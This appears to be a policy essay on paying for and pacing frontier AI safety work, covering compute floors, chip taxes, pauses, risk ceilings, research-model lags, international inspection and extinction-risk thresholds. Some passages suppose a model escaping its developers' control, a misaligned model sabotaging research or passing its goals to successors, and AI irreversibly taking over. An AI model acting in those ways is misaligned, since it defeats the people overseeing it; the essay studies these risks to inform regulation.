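In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions this target alongside OpenAI's pledge. Unlike a fixed pledge, a target set as a share of the budget keeps pace as the budget grows, but a company that met it alone would fall behind its rivals.

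The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes a safety compute floor, a legal requirement that each company devote at least a set share of its compute to safety research. The floor might start near 5 percent and later rise to 25 percent. Companies would also have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research once the safety floor reached 25 percent.

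The table applies these shares to Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, doubled to give a yearly rate. It leaves out salaries.

| Rule | Safety compute a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported share, 6% of research compute | $0.7 billion |
| 5% of all compute | $0.9 billion |
| A third of research compute | $4.0 billion |
| 25% of all compute | $4.5 billion |

The starting floor would barely change Anthropic's spending, but the later floor would cost the company about two and a half times what all philanthropists together expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

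### Taxing chips or rewarding safety

In his paper on AI risk, Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should pay for safety research. Every company that bought chips would contribute, so none could leave the cost to the others. An independent body could spend the money on research that anyone can use. If the tax added 1 percent to Anthropic's compute bill of roughly $18 billion a year, Anthropic would contribute about $180 million a year.

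A small tax wouldn't affect the race much, because each company would still want to be first. A large tax would take resources away from every company, and the results of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues suggest that this could reduce companies' own safety work in a market with few competitors. Research funded by the tax would have to make up for that reduction.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a special tax credit for safety research and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. A credit lowers the price of safety work without making capability research unprofitable, which should reduce opposition from companies. However, it also gives companies a reason to label as much of their ordinary research as possible as safety research.

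### Why publication might prevent relabelling

Under any floor or credit, a regulator would struggle to judge which research should count, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about the experiment than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project would let companies count research towards the floor only if they publish it. It would also let them meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

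Suppose a company uses $10 million of its safety compute to find a better training method. If it can keep the method secret, it might win $15 million of business from its rivals. If it has to publish, the rivals get the method for free, so their customers have no reason to switch. With a publication requirement, auditors therefore no longer have to decide whether the work was really about safety. They mainly have to check that the company published all of it.

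I think this would remove most, but not all, of the temptation. The company must use the compute anyway because of the floor, so avoiding capability work saves it no money, and it might still choose research that enlarges the market for every AI company. Foreign companies could also use the published methods. Requiring publication could harm safety too, because researchers who must publish their code may avoid experiments on the company's newest systems, which most need study.

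The AI Futures Project deals with some of these problems by starting the floor at 5 percent, a level it would accept even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise only if the work seemed to be improving safety. Companies could keep approved details secret, such as a model's design, but auditors with full access would make sure the companies published any capability gains. The customer floor needs protection too, since a company could have an outside firm generate training data and then buy it back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

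### Should customers or capability research pay?

A company that gives more compute to safety has to take it from something else. Gan's paper on compute allocation divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and inference, which means running finished models for customers. In his starting scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research gets 5 percent and inference gets 45 percent.

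If the resources for more safety research come from serving customers, customers get less service now, but every new model arrives on time. If the resources come from capability research, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. This delay also gives safety researchers more time before each new model, though people are exposed to the existing ones for longer.

Capability research also uses chips that may otherwise serve customers. Gan's scenario ends when AI surpasses the best human experts, and the company then no longer needs chips for capability research. If it can use those chips to serve customers, customers lose a lot when it finishes a month later. If the chips are unsuitable or there is no demand for them, the delay does much less harm.

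To compare the two sources, Gan imagines a regulator who lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the 18 months. He assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute they get. If customers pay for everything, their share can therefore fall to

45 × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35.2 percent,

and safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The table compares ways to pay for slightly more safety compute from that point. It sets both the danger removed and the cost at 100 when customers pay.

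| Who gives up the compute | Danger removed | Cost to customers | Danger removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 125 | 168 | 0.74 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 1.33 |

Taking compute from capability research always removes more danger here, because of the extra time for safety work. Whether it is the better bargain depends on how much customers gain when the company finishes. The two sources are equally good when finishing would raise the value of the service by 34 percent. With the square-root rule, that happens when the customers' share afterwards is

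0.352 × 1.343² ≈ 0.635, or 63.5 percent.

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after it finishes, they should pay for the extra safety research. If their share would be smaller, some of the resources should also come from capability research.

### Why early safety spending protects more

Safety knowledge stays useful after researchers discover it, so earlier discoveries reduce more danger. A method that halves all later danger removes half of the total if researchers find it at the start, but only a quarter if they find it after half of the danger has passed. In Gan's scenario, the company's compute doubles every six months and its models keep improving, so customers also lose much less service if the company gives up 10 percent of its chips in the first month than in the last.

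With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the company gives safety more than a third of its compute at first and then reduces the share in steps, customers lose the same amount of service overall, but the risk falls to 51 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the same plan lowers it to 14 percent. Gan also tested plans that could take compute from capability research. At this budget, none he found lowered the risk by even one more percentage point.

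The case for starting early is weaker if safety research depends on the number of chips it gets rather than its share of them. Gan assumes that progress depends on the share, so 10 percent of the compute produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, when the company has eight times as many chips. Researchers who need very large experiments might learn more from 10 percent in the last month, but they would have less danger left to prevent.

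### How much depends on the assumptions

The 63.5 percent threshold stays the same whether the risk is 75, 25 or 5 percent. In Gan's model, a higher risk estimate increases the risk reduction from each source of compute by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which source is better value. Two legislators who disagree strongly about the danger could therefore agree on who should pay for a given safety programme.

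The threshold depends heavily on other inputs. If the value customers get from extra compute falls off faster than the square-root rule implies, taking compute from them hurts more, and the threshold can rise above 100 percent. The compute for safety should then come from capability research, whatever happens to the chips later. It should also come from capability research if that research already uses more than about 64 percent of the compute, because each further cut causes less delay. A larger safety programme also favours taking compute from capability research, since customers who have already given up a lot feel each further loss more.

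Anthropic's accounts are weak evidence that the company should take the money for more safety research from capability research. Gan calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining share, at least 73 percent, is above the 64 percent threshold at which Gan's answer changes, although part of it went to free users and internal work. In 2025 the corresponding share was at least 62 percent, just below the threshold.

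Most of the model's inputs are judgments. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month period come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan's 25 percent is a more cautious alternative. To estimate how productive safety research is, he takes the group's guess that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent and assumes a 12-month pause would have the same effect. Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge a year of compute produces.

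The model also has only one company, which obeys the regulator. In Gan's race model, where companies care about the prize and not about serving customers, requiring each company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety leads it to raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and serve no customers. Real companies need revenue and wouldn't go that far, but a safety floor alone would still let them take the compute for safety from their customers. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent customer floor would prevent this, so that compute would have to come from capability research.

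## Does slowing development reduce the risk if safety research is slow?

Slowing AI development lowers the risk mainly if safety researchers use the extra time to discover something useful. A slowdown also exposes people to existing models for longer, so its net effect depends on how productive the research is and how dangerous those models are.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level. For example, a model might escape its developers' control in any month it is in use, so the risk grows with each month. Step risk comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. If developers slow down without learning anything, they face the same step risk, because they take the same steps, but more state risk, because they spend longer at each level.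 A halt stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues to build up.

Suppose a company's step to its next model carries a one-off risk of 10 percent, and the danger is over if that step goes well. The company can take the step now or wait a year. While it waits, its present model carries a smaller risk every month, but safety research may reduce both risks.

| Risk from the present model | Take the step now | Wait a year, research achieves nothing | Wait a year, research removes 5% of the danger each month |
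|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a month | 10% | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| 1% a month | 10% | 22% | 14.6% |

These totals are sums of the probabilities, so they slightly overstate the combined risk. In the last column, research cuts the step risk from 10 percent to 5.4 percent in both rows. Waiting adds only 1.8 percentage points of risk when the present model is fairly safe, but 9.2 points when it is dangerous, which is more than the research removes. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, so the first row is probably closer to the situation in 2026, though stronger models could change that.

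### When standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that slower progress can raise the total risk to humanity. In their simplest case there is only state risk, and the danger δ at any moment depends on the level of technology, A. The cumulative risk over all future time is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

and the chance that humanity survives forever is e⁻ˣ. Since dA/dt is the speed of progress, passing through a range of technology levels twice as fast halves the risk from that range. If technology stops for good at a level with any danger at all, humanity eventually dies out. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent after 1,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. Faster growth also brings forward the higher spending on safety that Aschenbrenner expects from richer societies.

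Slowing development can reduce the risk if safety improves with time and not with technology. In one example, the danger at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor of 1/(1 + t)², which shrinks over time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving forever. If it grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Alignment resembles this example if researchers need a certain number of years to solve it, however advanced the models are.

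Step risk also weakens the case for speed. If the danger of a step is proportional to how fast developers take it, the pace doesn't directly change the total risk. If the danger grows faster than that, slower progress is safer up to a point. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate of growth is still above zero as long as any state risk remains.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe accelerating technology in general, and they expect it to raise the risk mainly when policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. Many people who want to slow AI think both conditions hold. A law that paused frontier AI would let medicine and alignment research continue. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and advanced AI would have removed them, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of risk. Their argument is strong against stopping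 technology forever but much weaker against a pause of a few years.

### Three ways to slow the frontier

Besides compute floors for safety research, the AI Futures Project has proposed three ways for the US government to pace development. The simplest, which the group regards as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data and find more efficient ways to run their models. The requirement would also leave no compute for safety research, though the group would allow some if regulators could distinguish that research from capability research.

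A different rule would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each better model speeds up the next. The lag would slow progress most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to the next model. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

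The group prefers a risk ceiling. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, say, 1 percent a month. A company would have to slow down only when its work was dangerous. It could also meet the cap by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

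But a ceiling depends heavily on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to do alignment research that takes years to produce results. And 1 percent is a very high risk by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

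### The 75 percent scenario and the rival's deadline

In the group's worked example, the 18 months of full-speed development after AI fully automates coding carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group thinks a good risk ceiling could lower that to about 40 percent. The numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

The 40 percent risk is roughly the total from three companies each running a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42. If the ceiling stretched development to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 60 percent. A slowdown therefore reduces the total only if it lowers the average monthly risk enough to offset the extra months.

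The example also requires the United States to stay ahead of China. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using methods American researchers discovered. The United States could therefore delay by about a year on its own. The group adds that better security during a slowdown might lengthen the lead, since at full speed China could steal the strongest models soon after companies build them.

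### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

A regulator who promises both a risk ceiling and a maximum delay is relying on safety research to progress quickly enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how quickly, using the AI Futures Project's example. He measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At any moment,

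hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e⁻ˢ.

F is the capability of the strongest model, h is state risk, k is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Each addition to S lowers both kinds of risk by the same proportion, for the current strongest model and every later one.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach it.

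He assumes that a month of research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Putting all the compute into safety multiplies the share by 20, but because of diminishing returns, researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the total is

5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 months of full-speed development and a year of delay. If research is less than 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises. The true threshold is higher, because 0.57 assumes that safety research gets all the compute for 30 months, leaving none for building the final model.

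A lower risk estimate makes a fixed ceiling much easier to meet. If full-speed development carries a 10 percent risk and the rest of the scenario stays the same, the final model's hazard is about 4.4 times the ceiling. Researchers then need to halve the hazard just over twice, which takes about six months, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.21. If the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion to the lower risk, the minimum stays at 0.57.

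### Learn first, then replay

Gan also describes a plan that would keep both promises. For the first 12 months, companies put all their compute into safety research and don't improve their models. Then they follow the original 18-month development path at its original pace.

This works because compute keeps doubling every six months, so after a year the companies have four times as much. They can then repeat the original path with 12.5 percent of their compute instead of 50 percent, and put the other 87.5 percent into safety. The companies can keep both promises under this plan if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 2 percent at the productivity he assumes and 8 percent at 0.69 times that level. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times what he assumes, nobody knows whether some other plan would succeed.

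Under this version, customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received.

The plan also depends on early safety discoveries still applying to much stronger models. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as models improve, doing safety research before developing further is worthwhile only if that research is more productive than Gan assumes. Otherwise, companies might do better to develop further before pausing, especially if stronger models also make safety research easier.

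### How slow can research be before a pause stops helping?

Keeping the risk below a strict ceiling is much harder than lowering it somewhat. Gan gives a simple test for a short pause after which a company resumes at its old pace. The pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the proportion of later danger that a month's research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the beginning of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month's pause therefore saves about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and costs about 0.002. Research could be around fifty times less productive, and an immediate pause would still break even.

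After month 15.9 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the total risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Slow research is therefore a weak argument against an early pause, but it is a good reason to doubt a promise that the risk will stay below 1 or 2 percent a month. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, companies that obey his risk ceiling fall 25 months behind the full-speed schedule, about twice the delay the deadline allows. If it is a quarter as productive, they fall 52 months behind.

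### If research achieves nothing

The pacing rules have very different effects if safety research produces no knowledge. The table shows how each changes the 75 percent risk in Gan's scenario. He sets the compute floors so that 7.7 percent of compute goes to capability research. He uses a 21-month lag because it takes up the full year of allowed delay.

| Rule | Change in the risk, in percentage points |
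|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start, then full speed | −4.7 |
| More safety compute, with no slowdown | 0 |
| Compute floors | +5.4 |
| 21-month lag on research models | +16.8 |

Compute floors raise the risk because companies spend longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones, without learning how to make them safer. The lag is worse because most of the delay it causes comes near the end, when state risk is highest.

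A pause can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything during it, because it shifts time from dangerous models to a safe one. During the pause, companies have only the first and safest model, so a year of waiting adds just 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Their compute quadruples in that year, so once they resume, they finish in about 11 months instead of 18. They spend less time with each dangerous model, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The net reduction is 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to about 70 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because companies would then spend the year with a much more dangerous model.

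### The overhang objection

Many critics of a pause would count the fast catch-up as a danger. They worry about an overhang, a stock of compute that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden leap in capability afterwards. The AI Futures Project shares this worry about long international agreements, and its plan for such an agreement would let each side destroy the other's compute if the agreement collapsed.

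Gan's surprising result depends on his assumption that step risk is proportional to speed, so that a company faces the same total step risk whether it advances quickly or slowly. This assumption may be wrong, because developers who move faster have less time to notice a problem in one model before they train the next. If taking a step twice as fast doubled its danger, then by a rough calculation, catching up after the pause would add nearly 0.3 to the cumulative hazard. That is more than the 0.173 the pause removes, and the risk would end up a few percentage points above 75 percent.

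A government could prevent most of the overhang's effect by continuing to limit capability research after the pause. Learning first and then replaying includes such a limit, because companies return to their original pace and use the extra compute for safety. The overhang is a strong objection to a pause that simply expires, but lasting limits would weaken that objection.

### Learning by building and learning by waiting

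Some knowledge about AI comes only from building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that discover a technology's effects by expanding it, but can't undo the expansion if it proves harmful. They may also learn more by waiting, but that postpones the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to other people or gains more from success.

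They find that the policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring and holds it when the evidence is bad. The company can always expand more slowly than the cap allows, but because it is less cautious than society, it will do so only when it has learned something that would make society want it to slow down too. The regulator can therefore leave that decision to the company without knowing what the company has learned.

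If the number of possible technology levels is finite, this speed limit is also the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator will never have reason to abandon. Companies have less to gain from waiting for the regulator to drop such a rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the result still holds if safety research can make a dangerous technology safe while people wait.

The paper doesn't calculate where the limit should be. It argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since researchers have learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. That is a fair point about the models of 2023, but it is weaker evidence about models that could take over, because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. The paper also assumes that the regulator controls the only company,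 so its analysis leaves out foreign rivals.

### When another country keeps racing

If one country slows down alone, its rival may build the dangerous models instead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind and makes half as much progress on safety. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress in AI comes from ideas that spread from the leader. That contribution falls toward zero as the gap closes, so if the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

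| What the countries do | Risk of a catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months with safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months with safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months with safety research | 7% |
| The leader adopts compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% |
| The leader adopts a lag on research models | 87% |
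| The leader adopts a risk ceiling | 97% |

The ceiling and the lag lower the risk from the leader's own models but raise the risk for the world. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, which gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous levels with much less safety knowledge. The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling partly because it slows companies when their models are most dangerous, but if Gan is right, that is also the worst time to let a racing rival catch up.

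All these figures hold only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI projects, for example by using its AI to defend everyone. If the second country also finishes, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent. A legislator who doubts that the winner could stop the other country's AI should place little weight on the lower figures.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

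Both countries can pause for longer if they agree to do it together, but each must then worry that the other will cheat. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower that starts when the pause begins would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen model, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The leader therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, even though its visible advantage stays the same.

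Inspections can deter cheating if they are likely enough to uncover it before it succeeds. If a secret programme needs w months to succeed and inspectors find it at a rate of m a month, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country, because cooperation already gives it most of what it wants. As w shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent requires more intensive and expensive inspections. Each country will pay no more than it gains from cooperating, and in the example the cost reaches that limit when w falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

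Halving the cost of inspections keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign. Committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors check it also extends the agreement, to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable to each country. The AI Futures Project's international plan includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper inspections, a larger gain from cooperation or slower growth in compute.

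The dates are only illustrations, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and to control over AI. Growing compute shortens the warning time whatever those values are, so that general pattern is more reliable. The effect is largest between close rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline cost of inspections, no agreement would be possible even at the start.

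### What researchers would have to measure

The most important unknown is still how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can measure a model's failure rate in tests, but they don't know how much reducing that rate lowers the chance that a far more capable model takes over.

They also need to know how well safety methods carry over to stronger models. Chen and colleagues saw encouraging gains in somewhat larger models, but those models are still far from superintelligence. Companies could extend this evidence by testing old safety methods on every new model and publishing how much of the benefit remains.

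To tell state risk from step risk, companies would have to record when serious problems appear. If most appear soon after a new model arrives, step risk probably dominates and continuing to use an existing model while waiting is fairly safe. If they keep appearing at a steady rate for as long as the model is in use, a long pause is more dangerous. Comparing quick and slow model releases might show whether releasing models faster adds danger, though minor incidents may not predict catastrophes well. Governments would also need better estimates of how much a rival's progress depends on copying the leader, because that determines how long the leader can wait.

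A regulator doesn't need to know research productivity exactly. In Gan's scenario, it could promise both the ceiling and the deadline if it had evidence that productivity is at least 0.69 times what he assumes. With evidence that productivity is at least as high as he assumes, companies could spend 7.5 months on safety research before resuming development, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of their service over five years instead of 13 percent.

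## How much extinction risk would justify a halt?

A halt can lower the risk of extinction and still be a mistake, because people lose any benefits stronger AI would have brought in the meantime. Several economists and philosophers have calculated how large the risk must be to justify that loss. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent, mostly because they disagree about how much AI could improve and lengthen people's lives.

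### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a society that can switch on a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

g ≥ δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the 2023 working paper, Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and she consumes about $40,000. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, another year gains her 10 percent of her consumption and costs her 6 percent, so she should switch it on. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and she should leave it off.

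As people get richer, v rises, and at a 1 percent risk society should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility flattens faster, at the rate Jones also uses in his model of safety spending, society stops after four and a half years. By then it is 57 percent richer and has accepted a 4 percent risk.

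Jones also considers a single choice between building the AI, taking all the risk at once, and never building it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. γ measures how fast utility flattens, and γ = 1 corresponds to log utility.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
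| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit. If the average American is at 6 on this scale, unlimited wealth would raise her only to 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent.

Extra years of life have no such ceiling in the model. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year, the longer life is worth 67 years today and the shorter one 50. They should accept up to a 25 percent chance of death (1 − 50/67) to get the longer life, before counting any gain in consumption.

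The thresholds are also higher for poorer people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption, so she should switch on the AI even at the 2 percent annual risk that the average American rejects.

### Adding a pause for safety work

Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds that possibility and assumes 2 percent growth when the AI is off. This background growth alone weakens the case for taking risks. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth when the AI is on and a 1 percent annual extinction risk, it reduces how long it is best to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

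Houlden then tries a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause improves welfare only if utility flattens slowly and either the safety gain is the larger of the two or the discount rate is low. But in August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in a related calculation of the best pause length. The corrected calculation favors a pause in some cases, so the extension is weak evidence against a pause.

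### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

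He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years at 3 percent, it would be about 44 percent even with the 1,400 years.

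The 97 percent figure also applies only if the alternative is never to launch. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk, but it also gives the average person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Because the launch had only an 80 percent chance of saving her, this reduces her chance of being saved by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

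In general, people should keep waiting while the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait while the risk is above | Best wait from 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
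| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure corrects a misprint that a reader pointed out in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Waits are short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are also short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, unless the risk is extreme.

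### The cost of a short wait

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for short waits. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it overstates deaths in the first few years, because most people die old.

With the actual death rate and 10 percent yearly progress, the threshold for waiting drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who starts at a 20 percent risk should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The correction matters less if life after the launch would also be better. When Bostrom assumes a doubled quality of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the correction lowers the threshold from 25 percent to about 16 percent.

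### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, that system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before release is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent, and five years if it starts at 95 percent.

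If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, faster development would often be better under the model. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best plan would be to skip the five years of development entirely, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

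His main version assumes that the finished system is harmless until people release it. In Gan's scenario, a late pause can raise the risk because the strongest model is already dangerous while researchers study it. The best time for a pause therefore depends on whether a company can safely contain a system it doesn't yet trust.

Bostrom finds it fairly attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But a government ban might push development into military projects or harden into a permanent prohibition. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

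### What the critics say

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future people and considers only the length and quality of life, when many people also care about what happens after they die. Readers made similar complaints below the paper. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately. He adds that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. These replies defend his choice of subject, but they give a legislator who cares about future generations no reason to use his thresholds.

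One reader also objects that the main models treat superintelligence as the only route to a much longer life. The reader points out that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives within a few decades, and leaves out cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replies that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. The paper does consider a large fall in the death rate without advanced AI. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years.

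People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom hopes to give everyone, so by his formula she gains nothing from an early launch and should wait as long as extinction risk is falling. If that risk is falling by a tenth a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want a launch once it drops below about 50 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests giving extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, which favours launching sooner.

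That argument assumes that the worse off will share in the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the extra 1,360 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and everyone else would bear the risk without benefiting. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a reader who made a similar point that a patient decides whether to have surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to help her. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is misleading because a patient risks her own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused.

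### When harm can't be undone

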